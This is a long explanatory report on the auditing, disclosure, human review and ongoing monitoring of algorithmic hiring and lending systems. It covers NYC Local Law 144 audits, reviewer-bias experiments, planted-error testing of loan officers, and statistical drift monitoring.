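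### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Those organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software falls under the law.

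In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports only nine of 386 ratios below that mark. The two results can be reconciled because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and fell at random, a report with 30 ratios would have an even chance of containing at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, because testing many groups produces false alarms. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

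Missing data is a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

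Suppose a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants and 60% of the applicants in the most selected group, while another 50 people did not state their race. The published ratio, which leaves those 50 out, is 50% / 60%, or 0.83. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 50 / 150, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.11. Under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group being measured, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. They acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic, but even the second leaves considerable doubt about the published ratios.

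An employer's audit may contain little or none of its own data, because the rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical results. The auditor DCI Consulting produced all of these reports, and nearly all of them covered tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may well explain the identical results, but nobody outside can confirm this.

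About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law permits when there are too few records. One such audit drew its scores from a random number generator, so its results would show no bias even if the tool was biased.

An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law also requires a date of first use, and 86% of the audits lacked a recognisable one.

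Some vendors and auditors still drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. An auditing firm gave passes even in some audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed anyone.

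### The risk of publishing a bad result

An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone planning to sue it for discrimination. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine only if the city finds out, and *Null Compliance* puts that fine at no more than $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Lawyers may therefore reasonably advise a client not to publish. Federal agencies have lately turned away from the kind of claim that relies on such ratios, but applicants can still sue.

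Some employers appear to hold back bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the *Null Compliance* researchers asked about it, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. The published audits are probably more favourable than the unpublished ones, so their average is not a reliable guide to hiring software in New York as a whole.

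Lawmakers could change this by setting a minimum ratio, or by guaranteeing that a published audit will not be used against the employer. A minimum could encourage employers to adjust a tool only until it reaches 0.80, while protection would deprive people with genuine claims of evidence. *Null Compliance* leans towards a minimum but acknowledges that any figure would be arbitrary.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but drops the compulsory audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must instead give a written notice stating the tool's purpose and trade name, the data it analyses and where that data comes from. An earlier version of the bill would also have required them to state the core reasons for an adverse decision. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when they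 judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools but not to publish the results.

### Enforcement

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. Its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has a link for reporting an employer but no list of published audits. An applicant therefore has to notice that a document is missing, guess that the law required it, and complain.

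New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received only two complaints about automated employment decision tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 over that period and published the results in December 2025. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

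The Comptroller also rechecked the 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had hardly used its own investigation procedures or the technical help available from another city office.

Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison is good evidence of how carefully the city read the documents but doesn't cover employers that published none. The 17 violations are only potential, several may be at one company, and DCWP declined to investigate them all fully.

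DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its helpline lost three calls in four, so it was poorly placed to detect any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, who report this, write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They state that the law allows the city to investigate on its own initiative, whereas *Null Compliance* had interpreted it as giving no such power.

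New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) changed its tone on enforcement in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess their compliance. In May, a City Council bill proposed an office for AI oversight with its own complaint portal. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an autumn speech in which Levine stressed enforcing the laws the city already has. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities and reported a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division.

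The measures to enforce Local Law 144 so far consist of staff, plans and priorities. No fine under the law is publicly known, and an employer that ignored it in 2023 has probably saved money by doing so.

### Whether publication changes conduct

The best evidence that publicity can improve a system comes from outside auditors. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

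That pattern suggests that being named made a difference, but does not prove it. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2018, and the three named companies might have improved anyway or worked mainly on what the test measured. The auditors could do the follow-up only because they chose the companies and used the same photographs both times.

The audits published under Local Law 144 do not allow such a comparison. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but most lacked version numbers, so they could not tell whether a different ratio reflected a change in the tool. Some of the new audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Employers often replaced the old report with the new one, and the earlier results would have been lost without the researchers' archived copies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register with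 permanent copies and a standard format, which would solve these problems at little cost but would not identify employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them.

The only clear change of conduct reported in *Null Compliance* is that one company stopped using its tools for New York jobs. It is unknown whether this left its applicants better off. The researchers still think the law may do some good by making employers pause to measure and discuss what their software does.

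Voluntary documentation has a mixed record. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but were much less likely to fill in the sections deployers need most, on the model's limits and test results. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads then tended to rise. That gives developers a reason to write cards, though more downloads do not mean that people use a model more carefully.

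The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to tougher questions and companies new to the index, so it overstates how much any one developer changed. Even so, two years of publicity did not produce lasting progress, and a lender that rents a language model cannot assume that next year's version will be documented as well as this year's.

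### How notices affect applicants

Telling candidates that an employer uses AI in recruitment can change who applies. Florian Keppeler ran a field experiment with a public employer that approached 2,000 potential candidates. Those who learned that it had used AI in recruitment were less interested in its offer. In a recruitment drive for technology jobs, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci found that telling applicants AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from the software than from a human recruiter.

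The two results are compatible because a notice seems to put off people who expect a fair hearing from a human and to reassure some who don't. The lender might therefore see total applications fall slightly while applications from a group with bad experiences of loan officers rise. Before the law makes the notice compulsory, the lender could test this by showing it to a random half of its website visitors and comparing who completes the form in each half.

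Perceived fairness depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people judged decisions by an algorithm and by a manager to be equally fair when the task was mechanical, such as scheduling work. When the task seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring, they found the algorithm less fair than the manager and trusted it less. Lending lies somewhere between these two kinds of task. The sentence about the loan officer in the lender's notice would probably help, since people trust a system more when they hear that a human takes part.

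Applicants may also behave differently once they know that AI will assess them. In a series of experiments, Jonas Goergen and colleagues found that people who expect this present themselves as more analytical and play down intuition and feeling. Someone writing to the lender about a missed payment might leave out the divorce that explains it. If an officer reads the letters, the notice should therefore make that clear.

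Well-meant statements can do harm. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. In another experiment it cites, pro-diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal more about themselves to employers who then discriminated against them. Neither experiment was about AI, but both are good reasons to test a notice before relying on it.

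None of these studies supports hiding the system. A lender that stays silent to keep its applicants withholds information that would have changed their minds, and risks a worse reaction if they find out from someone else.

### Skill and user cost

Writing the documents takes little technical skill once the tests exist. The data scientist can fill in a model card in a day or two, and the notice needs someone who writes plainly and a lawyer who will keep it short. Reading audit summaries is far harder. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 116 audits, and had to write software to extract figures from tables in PDFs. If specialists need that long, job seekers cannot be getting much from the summaries.

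The ten-day rule can slow down hiring, because an employer that tells candidates only after they apply has to wait two weeks before using the tool. The employer can avoid the wait by putting the notice in the job advertisement.

The main burden on applicants is time. The lender's notice has about 75 words and takes some 20 seconds to read, or about 280 hours a year across 50,000 applications. Looking for an audit for 30 minutes at each of 40 employers would take a job seeker 20 hours and, at the rate in *Null Compliance*, turn up about two audits. The lender can spare people the search by linking the notice directly to a one-page summary of its audit, with the date, the groups compared and a sentence on what each figure means.

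## Having people review the system's recommendations

The lender promises applicants in its notice that a loan officer makes the decision. Whether this is true depends on how the lender organises the review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three things a reviewer can achieve, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or receives a case it cannot handle. In error detection, the person finds and corrects wrong outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests this is uncommon. Most of the evidence below concerns error detection.

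### Setting up the review

The lender must first decide which cases a person will review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who step in on exceptions, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and check overall results. The lender's officers are in the loop for the 22,520 recommended refusals. If nobody reviews the recommended approvals, officers can reverse a mistaken refusal but cannot stop a loan that the borrower will be unable to repay.

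The lender could concentrate on close calls instead. Suppose 8,000 of the recommended refusals carry a risk between 20% and 30%. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take 2,000 hours a year, slightly less than spending six minutes on each of the 22,520 refusals. But the worst mistakes may not be close calls. If the software treated an applicant's weekly income as monthly, it might put her risk at 60%, and no officer would open her file. The other refusals would also become fully automated, which gives applicants extra rights under EU data-protection law. A reasonable compromise is a short check of every refusal, more time for close calls and contradictory files, and a random sample of approvals.

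The next choice is what the loan officer sees. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how the style of AI advice affected people deciding whether to call for medical or police help in mental-health crises. Participants were more likely to make unbiased decisions when the advice described the situation than when it told them what to do. The lender's screen could likewise show "debt payments are 29% of income, one missed payment in two years" without the word "refuse".

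*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which risk scores did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them, because people anchored on the score. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that the 288 participants in a loan experiment followed the AI more, and with less mental effort, when it displayed high confidence. A label such as "94% confident" is therefore safe only if the model is right in about 94% of such cases.

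Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the system. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that review doesn't affect the outcome when people lack the time, training or formal authority to do so. Small details of the software can have a similar effect. If accepting a refusal takes one click and overruling it takes a written reason and a manager's signature, a busy officer will accept it. The lender should ask for a one-line reason whether the officer accepts or overrules the refusal.

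### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To simulate a job, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, and to simulate a loan, each received money to invest and partly repay.

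The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left both out, which reduced their accuracy. In the lending version, it fell from 92% to 85%.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, so people using a generic model could see plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

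Participants given the generic model followed it just as readily as others followed the fair model. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it, does not explain this result well, although it is the usual explanation for such results. Even when the AI's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, even though most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They often disagreed with the AI, but this did not remove its bias. Their own preferences also affected their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to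 prefer Italian ones, to the same degree whether they had advice from either model or no advice at all.

People sometimes follow biased advice much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which participants chose the candidates a race-biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw only six facts about each applicant and had a few euros at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. But they were also warned that the system might discriminate, and few employers would warn staff so plainly.

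Thirteen of the professionals then took part in hour-long interviews and small-group workshops, where they thought aloud while repeating parts of the task. Most were positive about AI. They were happy for it to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

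The interviewees were few and had volunteered, but their answers suggest that telling officers to "use your judgement" will not produce fairer lending if everything else at work rewards low default rates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender could send each officer a quarterly count of how often they overruled the model for each group.

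### Warning reviewers about bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a more detailed warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without expert training to grant or deny parole based on altered versions of real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with the recommendation and a chart showing how strongly ethnicity biased the AI and which inputs contributed. The researchers simulated the AI and the charts, and the recommendations were right half the time.

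| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct among decisions to deny parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The chart made no difference to overall accuracy, and the small drop in agreement with the AI was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that it reduced automation bias. It also made the software significantly harder to use. Daish and colleagues still conclude that it made decisions fairer, because the gaps between groups shrank.

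That conclusion is doubtful because Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction, and such gaps shrink as people make more decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would, purely by chance, show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than that. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with these figures.

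The improvement in decisions to deny parole may have a similar cause. Half the candidates had reoffended, so any participant who was right more than half the time overall must also have been right in more than half of their denials, if they made any. The 45% average is therefore probably due to participants who denied parole to very few of the eight candidates. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle both points. Until then, the evidence that explanations help people correct unfair recommendations is weak. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see the AI marking women down, and explanations did not prevent a drop in accuracy among the 457 clinicians who used a biased AI in the study described earlier.

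### Making reviewers think first

Another approach, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to change when the recommendation appears. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, intuitive judgements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test, with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analysed the three forcing designs as one group, and found no significant differences between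 them. When the AI was wrong, the results for picking out the right ingredient were:

| | Followed the AI's mistake | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but when the AI's advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who never saw it. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, the forcing designs brought no real gain (57% against 56%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people also rejecting more of the AI's correct advice when they are made to think.

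Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a bad way for the lender to choose between screens. The forcing designs most helped people who enjoy mental effort. One commentator in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) suggests that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate the extra friction better than consumers do.

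Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which none of three forcing designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, researchers showed people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

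People who decide before seeing an AI's suggestion can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They were about as ready to take bad advice as good, and their accuracy rose slightly only because the AI was usually right. Asking them to reflect on the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy, though with 18 people per condition the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Gains from deciding first may also reflect closer agreement with the AI instead of better thinking, according to several studies cited by Cau and Spano.

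A more radical option is to remove the recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of words and asked whether they shared a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation said yes on less evidence than people without AI, although their overall accuracy was the same. Those who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but got no recommendation, required roughly as much evidence as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a recommendation.

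For the lender, having the officer decide before seeing the recommendation makes most sense for close calls, where an independent opinion is worth the extra minutes. Logging that first decision would also let the data scientist see how often the recommendation changed it, and in which direction, a benefit that does not depend on the disputed results.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, cannot show on its own that review works, though many organisations would cite it as evidence. A low rate could mean that officers approve everything without looking or that the model is usually right, and a high rate could mean that they check carefully or, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, follow their own preferences. The lender needs to know whether officers reject the right recommendations. It can test this by planting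 errors in their everyday work, like those in the trial of explanations.

Each test file has an invented applicant and a mistaken recommendation to refuse. The file might contain a misread income, a stranger's debt, or a letter and a bank statement that explain a missed payment. Officers know that tests happen but not which files are tests. The software intercepts their decisions on these files, so no decision letter goes out.

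The planted errors should be rare. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to detect. An officer who encounters an error in every fifth file will be far more alert than one who encounters one a day. Sixty planted errors a quarter is about one a day and takes six hours of officers' time in total.

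Suppose officers catch 24 of the 60. The detection rate is 40%, and the 95% confidence interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) = 0.40 ± 0.12,

or roughly 28% to 52%. If 5% of the real recommendations contained errors of this kind, about 1,130 a year, officers would let between 540 and 810 of them through. The test is too small for ranking individuals. An officer who caught 12 of 30 could have a true rate anywhere from 22% to 58%.

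Officers could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the lender must also measure false alarms. Two senior officers can recheck a sample of real refusals and pick out 240 that both consider sound. The table compares the lender's team with two imaginary ones.

| | Errors rejected (of 60) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 240) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's team | 24 | 24 | 16% |
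| Second team | 10 | 38 | 16% |
| Third team | 36 | 54 | 30% |

The first two teams have the same override rate, but the second rejects errors and sound recommendations almost equally often, as it would if it chose at random. To separate skill from willingness to object, Benk and Miller use two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Here H is the share of errors rejected, F is the share of sound recommendations rejected, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means reviewers are better at telling errors from sound recommendations, and a higher c means they demand more evidence before objecting. For the lender's team, H is 0.40 and F is 0.10, which gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of 0.8. The second team's d′ is almost 0. The third team's d′ is also 1.0, but its c is only 0.3, so it objects more readily and catches more errors.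 Better training or clearer files might raise d′, whereas telling reviewers to "challenge the model more" would probably just lower c.

To check for bias between groups, which planted errors in single files cannot reveal, the lender can give different officers files that match except for the applicant's name and compare how often they overrule the refusal. It should repeat both tests regularly, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits.

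### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy, so they apply even if the lender's officers catch only 40% of obvious errors. The first is accountability. An AI system cannot be liable for harm, so someone has to answer for the decision. The second is empathy, which lets a person take account of circumstances that the model has no input for. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives two examples from lending, a recent job change and temporary financial hardship. Review also lets applicants contest a decision by putting their case to someone who can change it.

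Each of these reasons has a weakness. Holding officers accountable is unfair if they have two minutes per file and no real power to disagree with the system. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers the last and weakest link in the chain, and object that the EU's AI Act leaves the design of oversight largely to providers, who may not know how a deployer will use the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a sensible condition for assigning responsibility, which is that the person understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. Relying on officers' empathy means giving them discretion, which they may use to favour applicants who resemble themselves.

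Contestability is the strongest of the three, but it supports appeals more than routine review. If one refused applicant in 20 appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the lender would need about 560 hours a year. An appeal also gives the officer the applicant's account of what is wrong, which the original file may lack. Appeals help only the people who ask for one, so the lender should keep routine review. But if the planted-error tests keep giving poor results, it should move some of the time spent on routine review to appeals and borderline cases.

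### Workload, skill and delay

At six minutes a case, reviewing 22,520 recommended refusals takes about 2,250 hours a year and costs €67,500 at €30 an hour. Each extra minute per case adds 375 hours and €11,250. If removing the recommendation slowed officers by the same proportion as participants in the word-theme experiment, a case would take ten minutes, and the lender would need about 1,500 more hours a year.

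This makes applicants wait longer. Suppose two officers each spend five hours a day on reviews. Together they can handle 100 cases a day, and 90 arrive. If one officer is ill for a week, 200 cases pile up, and the pair will need 20 working days to catch up. If a new screen lengthens each review from six minutes to eight, they can handle only 75 cases a day, and the queue will grow until the lender hires someone or the officers start to skim. The lender can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait and training a third person to help when the queue gets long. It should not shorten the queue by refusing people automatically.

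Reviewers need to know lending well enough to notice an implausible file, and to know where the model tends to fail. Experience alone is not enough. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI. Corrêa and colleagues write that people's skills decline as they rely on automation. The lender can keep its officers in practice by having each decide a few files a week without a recommendation. Five files would take each officer half an hour.

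## Monitoring and filtering the system while it runs

Even when loan officers catch most planted errors, the model they use may be out of date. A rise in interest rates, a new advertising campaign or a changed field in the credit bureau's files can make a model less accurate or less fair even if no one has altered it. Monitoring can reveal this drift within days or weeks instead of at the next audit. Runtime filters act sooner because they check each input or answer before it takes effect.

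According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), organisations typically audit consequential systems once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. The paper describes a credit model that passes its audit but serves a different mix of applicants six months later. The dashboard shows steady overall accuracy, but nobody is measuring the gap in approval rates, so no alert goes out when it widens past the limit that would have stopped the launch.

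### What the lender can watch

| What to watch | When the lender knows | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as incomes and empty fields | The same day | Applicants who look the same on paper but repay less often |
| Outputs, such as scores and recommended refusals | The same day | Changes that raise some scores and lower others |
| Errors, such as more defaults than the model predicted | Months or years later | Everyone who did not get a loan |
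| Gaps between groups | The same day for refusals, much later for defaults | Small groups, and groups the lender has no data on |

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) divides a monitor into three parts: a criterion for normal behaviour, the data to compare with it, and a statistical rule for raising an alarm. The lender should decide on all three in advance, as it does with the metrics for a fairness audit.

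An overall score can hide a fault that affects only one topic. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a language model's answers getting worse on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, while one that tracked each topic separately did. The lender's assistant could get worse at questions about self-employment while its average score barely moved.

### The population stability index

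Banks commonly summarise a shift in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bands and compare each band's share now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is band i's share in the reference period, aᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band that grows and a band that shrinks both add a positive amount, so changes cannot cancel out. Suppose the lender sorts its applicants into three bands by predicted risk:

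| Band | Reference | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The lender's index of 0.063 would therefore prompt no action, although the riskiest band has grown by half, from about 830 to 1,250 applicants a month.

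The rule of thumb also does not account for sample size. With about 4,200 applicants a month, the index would rarely exceed 0.002 by chance, so a value of 0.063 is certainly a real change. In a branch with 40 applicants a month, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about one month in seven. The lender should set its own alarm level based on its number of applicants, and plot the riskiest band's share separately.

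*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes such measures as an early warning and lists their limitations. A score can stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates make the same people less able to pay. The index also cannot distinguish a change in who applies from a change in how one characteristic behaves. If the high-risk band grows, someone still has to find out whether poorer people are applying or the software has started misreading incomes.

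### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

Suppose a data scientist tests every Monday whether the gap between two groups has widened, using the past week's applicants and the usual 5% threshold. Even if the gap never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Ten such metrics would produce about 26 false alarms a year. Investigating them at half a day each would take 13 working days, and staff would learn to ignore later alarms.

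Adding each week's data to all the earlier data does not solve the problem, because each repeat of the test is another chance for a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reported that an ordinary test had the intended false-alarm rate of 10% when run once, but soon exceeded it under continuous monitoring. Li re-ran a standard test after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

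A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate however often anyone looks. One kind works like a series of bets, an approach that *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops for several definitions of group fairness. A simplified version for the lender runs as follows:

1. After the data correction in the audit, the model recommended approval for 61% of group A and 52% of group B. The software picks one new applicant from each group at random and keeps the pairs in which the model recommends only one of the two. At those rates, it is the group A applicant in 59% of such pairs.
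2. The software starts with an imaginary €1. For each pair, the sum grows by 8% if the model recommended the group A applicant and shrinks by 12% if it recommended the other.
3. These bets break even on average if group A comes out ahead in 60% of pairs. At the current 59% they lose slightly. If the gap widens, they start to win.
4. The software raises an alarm when the sum reaches €20.

Ville's inequality guarantees that a bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that this suits monitoring because ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a sample size fixed beforehand, whereas a monitor stops whenever the data look bad.

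This protection delays the alarm. If group B's approval rate fell from 52% to 46%, the alarm would typically come after about four weeks, or about one week if the rate fell to 40%. Even four weeks is much sooner than a yearly audit.

### How deployed systems have drifted

Some of the longest monitoring records come from hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on US veterans' operations in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every quarter until 2023, on nearly 1.6 million later cases. At the start, the models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and these gaps widened over the decade. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

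Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that software recalibrated whenever predictions drifted across all patients. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. It also corrected the pneumonia model's risk estimates more for men, who accounted for about nine in ten cases, so the sexes ended up further apart on that measure than if the model had not been updated. A lender that retrains its model to restore overall accuracy should therefore compare the new version's performance across groups before releasing it.

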